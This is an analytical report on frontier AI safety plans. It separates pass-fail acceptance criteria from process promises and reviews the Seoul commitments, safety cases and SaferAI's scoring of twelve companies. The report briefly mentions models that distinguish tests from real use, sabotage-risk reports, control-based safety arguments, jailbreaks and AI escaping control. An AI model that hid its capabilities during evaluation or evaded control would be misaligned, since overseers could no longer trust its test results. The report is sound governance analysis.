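# Pass-fail acceptance criteria and process promises in frontier AI safety plans

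## What safety plans promise

A frontier AI safety plan is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from them, for instance the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers also call such a document a frontier safety framework or policy. The sentences that matter most in it are promises, and they differ in what they commit the company to. Here are two invented ones:

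- We will not release a model if the chance that it contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people or more exceeds one in 10,000 per year.
- Before we release a model, we will write a safety case and consult outside experts about it.

A company breaks the promise about risk if it releases a model whose risk exceeds the stated limit. This is hard to show because nobody can observe a chance of one in 10,000 directly, and the promise doesn't specify whose estimate counts. Still, releasing a model after an agreed estimate put its risk above the limit would clearly break the promise. The company breaks the promise about experts only if it skips the safety case or the consultation, which anyone with access to its records could quickly check. It would keep that promise even if it released a model that every expert had called dangerous.

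The limit on risk is an acceptance criterion, a condition set in advance that a model or its safeguards must meet before the developer may proceed. The pledge to consult is a process promise, a commitment to carry out an activity whatever the result. Real sentences often combine the two, and classifying them takes a closer test than this one. Process promises are useful because a company that never asks an expert is unlikely to know whether it meets its own limit. They cause problems when a reader mistakes a promise to investigate a risk for a promise to keep it low.

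Anthropic published the first plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The concept came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve plans. Most of them cover the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. The list is deliberately short, because the plans suit only certain harms. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes these as harms that are severe, have a credible path from model to victim, are not already as easy to cause with existing tools, and might happen too fast for anyone to correct. For scale, the report cites Britain's National Risk Register,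 which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the nearest thing to a common specification for these plans. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit in Seoul, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI alongside firms such as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary, and each company agreed to publish a plan before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

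AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, two of which matter most. Under paragraph II, companies must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate.

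Paragraph IV covers what a company does when a model reaches a threshold, and it contains both kinds of promise. The companies undertake to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow", including one for going ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The document's firmest commitment applies "in the extreme", when no safeguard can bring a model's risks under the thresholds. In that case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

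That last sentence has the form of an acceptance criterion, and a strong one, because it covers development as well as release. How strict it is in practice depends on the thresholds, which each company writes for itself. A company may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the deployment setting, or other factors, so a list of dangerous abilities with no figure for risk would comply. The words "they assess" also mean that the company does its own assessment, and the preamble allows companies to change their approach later if they publish their reasons. However, a short note at the end adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold defined only as "unacceptable risk" fails that requirement.

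The government's own press release shows how a small change of wording can weaken the commitment. Its body repeats the commitment accurately, including the thresholds, but its summary omits them and describes the companies as agreeing not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". A company could satisfy the summary by declaring whatever safeguards it had sufficient, whereas the full text at least requires it to set a threshold beforehand.

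Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By METR's count, twelve had published plans by December 2025. METR's companion index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published nothing similar, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's announcement at its close. This would have given companies less control over the choice of threshold. A newer pledge deals more with activities than with thresholds. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier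 Responsibilities" centered on independent audits and internal controls. An auditor can find that a company has exceeded a limit only if the company has one.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Most plans base decisions about a model on its abilities, using what the Frontier Model Forum describes as an "if-then" structure. If a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer must add protections and judge whether they are good enough.

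Safety plans start with a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers derive it from a threat model, a plausible path from the model to a catastrophe. In 2025, for example, Anthropic set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy one. Developers then run evaluations to test whether a model can do the tasks that causing such a catastrophe would require. SaferAI, a non-profit that scores the plans in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls the measure behind a capability threshold a key risk indicator. A model past the threshold has the ability to cause harm if nothing prevents it, but it will not necessarily do so.

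A developer can safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and guarding its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model with no protections. The safeguard threshold is the level of protection these safeguards must reach. SaferAI calls the measure used for this threshold a key control indicator. G42, an Emirati developer, defines four levels of protection, which METR quotes. The second should prevent even a determined actor from reliably getting weapons advice from the model, and the fourth should withstand concerted attempts with state support.

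Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. To judge whether it is acceptable, a developer needs a risk tolerance: the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability of harm of a given severity over a given time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish this from a capability threshold. Their example of a direct limit on risk is that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than limits on capability, because people care about risk itself and capability is a proxy for it. Few developers have specified values for X and Y. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes risk thresholds as often implicit, so readers have to infer them from what a company says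 it would do, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

The limit in that example concerns an increase, so it also needs a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Amazon, for example, asks whether its model gives a material advantage beyond public research and existing tools. This approach means a company doesn't have to withhold a model that adds no risk. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross anyone's threshold but the total becomes significant. A baseline fixed at one date would avoid this problem, though the Forum objects that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. The Seoul text specifies no baseline, so two companies that both report staying below their thresholds could mean quite different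 things.

The last step is to decide whether to proceed, strengthen the safeguards or stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve plans and conditions for halting development in eight. Microsoft says it will pause both if it identifies a risk it cannot "sufficiently mitigate", and its reliance on a word like "sufficiently" is typical.

Some developers set out the reasoning for such a decision in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that a safety case must concern outcomes, so evidence that a developer ran the best available tests is not enough by itself. A proper safety case therefore includes an acceptance criterion, but a company that promises to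 "produce a safety case before deployment" has committed only to writing a document. To promise a result, it must also say that it will not deploy unless the case succeeds, and state how much risk the case has to rule out.

### When a test score stops being enough

In the early years of these plans, developers argued that a model was safe because it lacked the ability to cause the harm in question. Because they relied on these inability arguments, they could leave their risk tolerance vague with few problems. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes such arguments as the core of safety cases up to that time.

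*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways people or the model itself could cause one if nothing restricted them. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also complete. Developers train the model specifically to succeed at these tasks, so that a failure reflects inability and not a lack of effort or prompting. If the model still fails, the argument holds, provided that the model will not gain the ability after release and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider the last condition hard to establish, since no red team will think of everything.

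When a developer argues that a model is unable to help with a weapon, the acceptance criterion can be a test score. A model that truly cannot help adds next to nothing to the danger, so a developer willing to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk and a developer willing to accept one in a million will both release it. Their risk tolerance still matters because the tests may be wrong, and the inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch starts from a numerical limit. But the two developers could work for a long time without noticing that they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

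That stage has been ending since 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks for CBRN weapons, and Anthropic could no longer confidently place it below the threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently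 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Once a developer concedes that its model is able to do harm, it needs a different argument that the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn first to control (safeguards stop the model from doing harm), then to trustworthiness (the model could do harm but reliably will not), and eventually to deference (credible AI advisers vouch for other systems). All of these can fail some of the time. Anthropic, for example, said it expected people to find new ways around its new protections.

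Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year try to get help with a weapon from a capable model, that the safeguards stop 99 percent of them, and that one in 1,000 of those who get through goes on to cause a catastrophe. Ten people get through, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 percent a year. Better tests could make these figures more precise, but they would not show whether 1 percent is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent over a deployment period as an example of a limit. If that period is a year, the safeguards must stop 99.9 percent of attempts. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues treats a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with at least 1,000 deaths as too high. To stay below that, the safeguards must let through fewer than one attempt in ten million. The first limit is 10,000 times the second, and a company that promises to release only with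 "adequate" safeguards could mean either.

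## Telling a pass-fail criterion from a process promise

A promise to release a model only with "adequate" safeguards has the grammar of a limit, but no outsider could show that a company had broken it. Five questions separate such sentences from real acceptance criteria:

1. What quantity does the sentence limit?
2. At what value?
3. How will someone measure it?
4. Who judges the result?
5. What must the company do, or not do, if it misses the limit?

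A sentence that answers all five questions is an acceptance criterion, while one that only describes work the company will do is a process promise. Many sentences in safety plans fall between the two, and each missing answer gives the company a different way to keep its word while the risk grows. Before deciding that an answer is missing, a reader should check the plan's definitions and appendices, which may define a word that seems vague where it is used.

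SaferAI's study of twelve plans contains a useful specimen. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, looked for measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as "jailbreak success rate must be <1%", and found none. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) Their example has a quantity and a value but leaves the other three questions open. An invented version that answers all five might read:

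> An outside laboratory will spend two weeks trying to jailbreak each new model, using attacks it chooses and our published list of forbidden requests. If the laboratory judges that more than 1 percent of its attempts succeeded, we will not release the model.

Removing any one answer spoils it:

| Missing answer | What is left | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "We will not release a model that fails a two-week test by an outside laboratory." | Commission a test of something else, such as politeness |
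| Value | "We will not release a model if too many of the laboratory's attempts succeed." | Decide how many is too many after seeing the result |
| Method | "We will not release a model if the laboratory judges that more than 1 percent of jailbreaks succeed." | Ask the laboratory to try only crude attacks, nearly all of which fail |
| Judge | "We will not release a model if more than 1 percent of attempts succeed in a two-week test using varied attacks." | Rule that borderline answers don't count as successes |
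| Consequence | "The laboratory should find a success rate below 1 percent." | Release the model anyway and promise to improve it |

Even when a plan says who will judge the results, a problem remains because the judge is usually the company itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the laboratories' voluntary commitments as self-referential in every component because the laboratories define safety, evaluate themselves against that definition and interpret the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that no standardized external audits exist. A company that judges itself can still write an acceptance criterion, but an outsider can establish a breach only if the results become public.

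### Four kinds of commitment

The five questions show how firm a sentence is. A reader also needs to know what it is firm about, because a company can be equally strict about four different things. These examples are invented:

- A limit on risk: "We will not release a model that adds more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack killing 1,000 people."
- A limit on a proxy, either a capability or the performance of a safeguard: "We will not release a model that solves more than 40 percent of these virology problems."
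- A required control: "We will encrypt the model's weights, and two employees must approve any copy."
- A required activity: "We will commission a red-team exercise before release."

Commitments further down the list are generally easier to check but further removed from the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological risks describes this trade-off for limits. A limit on risk is the most direct, but estimates of future likelihood and severity are too uncertain to make it reliable in practice. A limit on capability is easier to measure. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier still, but it is a poor guide to danger because it doesn't measure what the model can do.

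A required control is close to an acceptance criterion because an inspector can check whether a control such as encryption is in place, but passing that inspection shows only that the control exists. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon their highest mark for security measures, partly because its plan names particular encryption standards. They also found that no company had proved that its security measures or its safeguards against misuse were sufficient to meet its own thresholds.

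Capability thresholds are easy to misclassify because they often look like limits but work as triggers for further action. The Forum recommends using its members' shared biological threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards, because an attacker with good advice would still need a laboratory and materials. Suppose a plan reads, "If a model scores above 40 percent, we will conduct a further assessment." The score is a clear pass-fail test, but failing it only commits the company to an assessment, and the company could then release the model whatever it found. To classify such a sentence, a reader should check what the plan requires once a model crosses the threshold.

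### Pass-fail and numerical are different things

A condition can be pass-fail without containing a number. One example is "We will not publish the weights of any model that has designed and produced a regulated pathogen without human help in a supervised trial." The people supervising the trial would know whether the model had done this. A practical test is to give the condition and the same evidence to two competent judges who can't confer. The condition is pass-fail if they would nearly always agree; otherwise, adding a number may help.

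A company can also promise to estimate the probability of catastrophe for every model, and to publish the estimate, without setting a limit on it. Other figures only define a term. OpenAI's plan defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell from it what probability of such harm the company would accept. The definition is useful because it settles part of the first question, but it cannot by itself stop a release.

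### Words that remove the content

Some sentences appear to answer all five questions but do it with a word that leaves the company free to decide later.

The word "may" makes the consequence optional. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's February 2025 plan used "would" for several commitments, including one to notify law enforcement immediately. By August the company had changed these to "may", so it can keep its promise without notifying the police. "May" is harmless when it lets a company go beyond a firm minimum, as in "we may also delay a release for other reasons."

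A promise to act "as appropriate" or "if deemed necessary" doesn't state what would require the action, and often doesn't state who decides. Google DeepMind wrote in one version of its plan that its safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. The next version says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", without identifying who decides. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the same problem in older industries, where neither a factory nor its inspector may know what an "appropriate" procedure for reducing toxic chemicals is. Inspectors then enforce the rule arbitrarily, and some may use the ambiguity in the factory's favor.

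Unless the plan defines "severe," one reader may take it to mean a thousand deaths and another a million, and both will approve of the same sentence.

Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it, and "meaningful uplift" does not specify how much help that is. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that in May 2025 all its members' biological thresholds relied on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. Each developer therefore had to judge how much was acceptable, which made the companies hard to compare. They also measured uplift against different baselines, with OpenAI using the tools available in 2021, Anthropic using the online resources of 2023, and Amazon setting no fixed date. A replacement threshold would have to specify both the amount of uplift and the baseline, for instance that novices complete a laboratory protocol twice as often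 with the model as with a search engine.

A promise to proceed only with a "strong argument" that the risk is low sets no standard for strength, though it sounds more demanding than requiring an ordinary argument. The people who want to release a model may be convinced by an argument that convinces nobody else. Like a promise to write a safety case, this promise needs a stated amount of risk that the argument must rule out, and it should also specify who must accept the argument.

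Companies have some reason to write this way. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be sensible while the technology is uncertain, and that a change in a published plan may not reflect a change in practice. They still score "we may consider" below "we will", because a plan should let people examine a company's practices before the danger arrives. A company that cannot yet choose a value can say so and give a date by which it will. Readers can hold the company to that date more easily than to an adjective.

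### When regulators prefer process rules

Governments choose between the same kinds of commitment when they regulate, and they often have good reasons to require a process. The alternative is a performance-based rule, which *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) defines as one that sets goals and lets firms decide how to meet them. The paper traces the idea back to Hammurabi's Code.

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by which stage of a firm's work they target. Performance-based rules target output, such as the amount of a pollutant that leaves a factory. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods. Management-based rules target planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures for dealing with them. In a safety plan, limits on risk and on proxies correspond to performance-based rules, required controls to technology-based rules, and required activities to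 management-based rules.

In their account, a performance-based rule works only if a regulator can measure the output, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. A technology-based rule works only if firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly. When neither condition holds, the case for management-based rules is strongest, because firms know more about their own hazards than any inspector does. Chemical accidents are an example, because they are rare, no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and plants differ greatly from one another.

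Frontier AI looks similar. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for regulating AI mainly through management, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to specify acceptable outputs in advance. Their argument is weaker for safety plans than for AI in general, since the plans cover a short list of catastrophes. They also allow for prescriptive rules where a risk is well specified, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves. Measurement is still difficult, though, because any limit on the probability of a catastrophe has to rest on estimates.

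A process rule can also require firms to produce pass-fail criteria. In the 1990s American regulators required meat, poultry and seafood processors to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm must analyze its production line, find the points where it can control a hazard, and set a critical limit for each point. It must also state how and how often it will check the limit, and what it will do about violations, including keeping the affected food off the market. Firms choose their own limits, much as AI companies do under the Seoul commitments, but government inspectors can read the plans and records. For meat and poultry, the Department of Agriculture added its own standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*.

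The results were mixed. *Salmonella* became roughly 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product, although Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, nearly all because the firm's hazard analysis was incomplete. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms tend to produce the required analyses "in the most pro forma manner".

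Coglianese and Lazer also work out when a duty to plan is enough by itself. Let *C* be what it costs a firm to study a hazard, and *M* what the firm gains or loses by acting on the findings. The firm learns *M* only after the study, so it decides whether to do the study by comparing *C* with the expected value of *M*, E(*M*). If E(*M*) is less than *C*, the firm won't study the hazard voluntarily. If *M* turns out to be positive, a regulator need only require the study, because the firm will then act out of self-interest. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this. It requires firms to plan reductions but not to follow the plans, and about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some projects. But if *M* is negative, the firm won't act on the study unless it is forced to. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably the one where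 a regulator must enforce both the study and the action.

A company that discovers its new model is dangerous will often face a negative *M*, because holding the model back means losing sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. A promise to assess the risk therefore achieves little without a promise to act on the assessment. A limit without a promise to investigate also fails, because a company that knows it must act on bad findings has a reason to avoid looking for them or to hide them.

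### Rewriting a promise in stages

Consider the sentence "We will consult experts and assess the risk." One telephone call to a professor and a paragraph in a memo would satisfy it. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compare five companies' plans with international risk management standards, where consultation means more than this. The standards distinguish it from communication, which only passes on information, and expect the feedback from a consultation to inform decisions. The memo recommends that companies define what triggers the involvement of outside experts, who takes part, and how their input affects the decision. A first revision can settle the trigger and the participants:

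> Before we release any model that outperforms our current one on our published biology tests, five biosecurity specialists from outside the company will each spend two weeks testing it, with and without its safeguards.

Anyone who can reach the specialists can now check whether the consultation took place. It is still a process promise, and "assess the risk" has dropped out. The next addition restores it, with a quantity and a method:

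> Each specialist will estimate the yearly probability that releasing the model with its safeguards would contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people or more.

The company could collect five alarming estimates and release the model anyway. It needs a value and a consequence:

> We will not release the model if the median estimate is above one in 10,000.

This is an acceptance criterion, but the company still picks the specialists and holds their answers. It could choose optimists, or convene a second panel if it disliked the first. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend fixing the possible decisions in advance, recording the evaluation, and stating how the company will treat insufficient evidence. The last addition does this and supplies an independent judge:

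> A university institute named in this plan will choose the specialists, collect their estimates and publish all five before any release. It will count a missing estimate as above the limit. If the model fails, we will either withhold it or strengthen its safeguards and return to the same panel.

Suppose the institute publishes estimates of one in 50,000, one in 20,000, one in 8,000, one in 5,000 and one in 1,000. The median, one in 8,000, is above the limit. If the company releases the model the following week without returning to the panel, anyone who has read the plan and the five figures can show that it broke its promise, even if they haven't seen the company's records and have no opinion about the biology.

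The promise still limits only the specialists' estimate of the risk, and all five may be wrong. A company that doubts anyone can judge such small probabilities could use the 1 percent limit on jailbreaks instead. A laboratory can measure the jailbreak rate directly, but the company would have to explain why 1 percent is low enough.

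## How many published plans state a risk tolerance

None of the twelve safety plans that AI developers had published by October 2025 stated a numerical risk tolerance. Most described in words the harms the company wanted to prevent, and OpenAI, xAI and Magic also gave at least a rough figure for the severity of those harms. But no company gave a maximum probability it would accept for such a harm. The count comes from SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored each plan against 65 criteria. A third version, published in 2026, has revised figures and a slightly different title.

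These twelve companies signed the Seoul commitments and then published a plan, so they are more forthcoming than the rest of the industry. DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither signed the commitments nor published a plan. Seventeen Chinese firms have also pledged to write plans, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but Stelling and colleagues could not find any that were public.

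### How SaferAI scores a plan

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, were based on everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For the later study, it read only the plans. Stelling and colleagues reason that a plan is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Counting every document had also favored large companies, which publish more. Because the method changed, a difference between a company's 2024 score and its later one doesn't necessarily reflect progress or decline.

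The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A plan gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. It gets 0 if it doesn't mention the matter, 25 if it addresses it partially with few details, and 50 if it takes a structured approach with important gaps.

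Scoring twelve plans on 65 criteria produced 780 scores. One researcher did the first scoring for three of the groups of criteria, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency across companies. The team published its reasons for each score, with quotations, so readers who disagree can find the sentence a score rests on. These notes run to more than 100,000 words, on a little over 100 pages of plans.

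Five of the criteria concern risk tolerance:

- The plan describes, at least in words, the most risk the company will accept in each area (27 percent of the tolerance score).
- It attaches probabilities to those descriptions (27 percent).
- It gives both severity and probability in numbers (27 percent).
- The company consults the public or regulators about its tolerance (10 percent).
- It justifies any large departure from the tolerances of other industries (10 percent).

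Stelling and colleagues' example of a fully numerical risk tolerance is a less than 1 percent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

### Scores on tolerance

The overall scores run from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. On tolerance alone every company scores below 25 percent:

| Company | Overall | Tolerance | Describing it in words | Attaching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
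| Meta | 21% | 22% | 75% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 10% | 0% |

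All twelve companies score zero for giving both severity and probability in numbers. A company could get about 27 percent by describing its tolerance perfectly in words and doing nothing else, so even Meta's leading score doesn't show that it set a numerical limit. Meta earned its 75 percent by listing catastrophic outcomes for each area it covers, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. It got 10 percent for probabilities because it wrote that it hopes publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

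The overall score is a poor guide to whether a plan states a risk tolerance. The tolerance criteria make up 35 percent of one of the four groups, or just under 9 percent of the total, so a company could in principle score 91 percent without stating how much risk it accepts. Anthropic has the highest overall score but shares fifth place on tolerance with three other companies.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best plan on every criterion. For governance the ceiling is 75 percent and the median score is 20, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another. For tolerance the ceiling is only 23 percent, one point above Meta's score, so the industry has no good example to copy. They suggest that companies could improve governance by adopting existing practices, since banks and airlines have long had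 risk committees and auditors, while analyzing AI risk may need methods that don't exist yet. That seems right for measuring the risk, but a company could say how much risk it would accept before anyone knew how to measure it.

The plans are much stronger on procedure than on risk tolerance. In the scoring table, ten of the twelve companies get at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, and six get 75 percent. A reader can often learn who will make the decision and which reports that person will see, but not how much risk would lead that person to decide against proceeding.

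A missing tolerance also affects the criteria that depend on it. One such criterion is whether a company has shown that its capability thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind has the highest score on this, 50 percent, because it gives reasons for the level of security it recommends at each threshold. However, it scores 4 percent for setting a tolerance. Its reasons may justify stronger security, but the company can't use them to show that the risk stays below a level it hasn't stated.

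The plans contain few numbers elsewhere too. Anthropic and OpenAI score 10 percent for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, and the other ten companies score zero. The best score for numerical capability thresholds is 25 percent, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic share. Security against theft of the model is a partial exception. Google DeepMind scores 50 percent for numerical thresholds there because it uses a graded scale of security levels from RAND, a research organization.

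Some companies also let their decisions depend on how much risk their competitors' models pose. Stelling and colleagues count this among the worrying trends since their earlier ratings, because such a company is partly relying on its competitors' risk tolerances. None of those competitors has published a numerical tolerance, so an outsider cannot use theirs to work out the company's own limit.

### Why xAI's score fell from 57 percent to 13

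In July 2025 one company appeared to have come much closer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, carried SaferAI's scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that month. xAI had 57 percent for setting a tolerance, and Meta was second with 24. The details are more surprising than the total:

| xAI's score for | July 2025 | Third version of the study |
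|---|---|---|
| Describing a tolerance in words | 90% | 50% |
| Attaching probabilities | 75% | 0% |
| Giving both severity and probability in numbers | 50% | 0% |

One likely cause is that xAI changed its plan. The July scores must refer to the February 2025 draft, since the final plan appeared in August. Stelling and colleagues note that the final plan dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and xAI's score for numerical capability thresholds fell from 75 to 10 percent. The August plan still defines a level of harm as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but SaferAI gives it no credit for stating an acceptable probability of such harm.

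SaferAI also changed its criterion after July, from whether a company had defined a tolerance for "most" risks to whether it had defined one for "all" risks. xAI has none for loss of control, so the change counts against it. This could explain part of the fall, but probably not the two zeros, because SaferAI gives partial credit freely and even gave Meta some for expressing a hope.

The scorers may also have judged the plan more harshly the second time. Stelling and colleagues list the scores that fell because of xAI's revisions, including those for outside testing and information sharing, but the list does not include tolerance. The tolerance score could therefore have fallen because of a weaker plan, a stricter criterion or a change of judgment.

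Changes of this last sort seem to have affected other companies' scores too. OpenAI's plan dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, so SaferAI probably read the same two texts both times. Yet both companies' scores for describing their capability thresholds in words fell from 90 to 50 percent, while OpenAI's score for its policy on halting development rose from 25 to 50 percent. Their scores for risk tolerance stayed at 16 and 7 percent. Stelling and colleagues say that they keep their method fixed so that people can track progress, but these differences are too large to treat a change in score as evidence that a plan changed, and it is safer to compare the plan's old and new texts.

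According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision lowered its score for describing a risk tolerance, partly because the new plan allows comparisons with competitors' risk. But the score is 10 percent in both the July table and the later one.

### Two readings of the same plans

The Future of Life Institute later compared the plans with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies should set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. The institute looked at eight companies and found no plan from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Its account of the other five differs from SaferAI's in two ways that affect the count of plans stating a risk tolerance.

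It credits xAI's August plan with two numerical limits. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. SaferAI gives the same plan zero for numerical thresholds on misuse safeguards, although Stelling and colleagues give a refusal rate above 99 percent as an example of such a threshold. xAI's requirement of an answer rate below 5 percent looks like the same kind of threshold, set less strictly.

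A zero is supposed to mean that the plan doesn't mention the matter, so 10 percent would have been fairer. SaferAI could defend the zero on the grounds that its criterion requires a level of protection that applies once a model crosses a particular capability threshold, and the Future of Life Institute itself observes that xAI's limits aren't tied to specific threat scenarios or safeguards. But SaferAI's claim that no plan contains a numerical limit on safeguards is too strong. Its claim about risk tolerance holds, because a rate of one answer in 20 doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

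The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI also define risk tolerance differently. The Future of Life Institute discusses capability thresholds under risk tolerance, and describes Anthropic's as the upper bound of risk that the company considers acceptable to manage under its existing safeguards. By that definition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have some kind of risk tolerance. SaferAI scores capability thresholds separately from risk tolerance, which is more useful because two companies with the same threshold may accept very different risks once a model crosses it.

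Both sources report that companies say little about how they set their limits. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had defined its thresholds, although the Seoul commitments include such an explanation. SaferAI gives eleven of the twelve companies a score of zero on consulting the public or regulators about their risk tolerance. The other, Google DeepMind, gets 10 percent for mentioning research and industry forums.

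### Which figures to quote

The study's figures differ between versions and within the third version. In the 2025 version, Anthropic scores 35 percent overall and the peer ceiling is 52 percent. In the third version, Anthropic scores 34 percent, and the ceiling is 54 percent in the results but 51 percent in the discussion and conclusion.

An overall ceiling of 54 percent is consistent with the results section, where the ceilings for the four groups are 47, 39, 54 and 75 percent and the overall ceiling is their average. The discussion replaces the 39 percent ceiling for risk analysis with 28 percent, OpenAI's own score in that group, which lowers the average to 51. Some governance scores also differ between the two sections. G42's, for example, is 38 percent in the results and 42 percent in the discussion.

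None of this changes the result on risk tolerance, where the third version's text and scoring table agree. Anyone quoting the other figures should take them from the table and name the version.

### How far to trust the ratings

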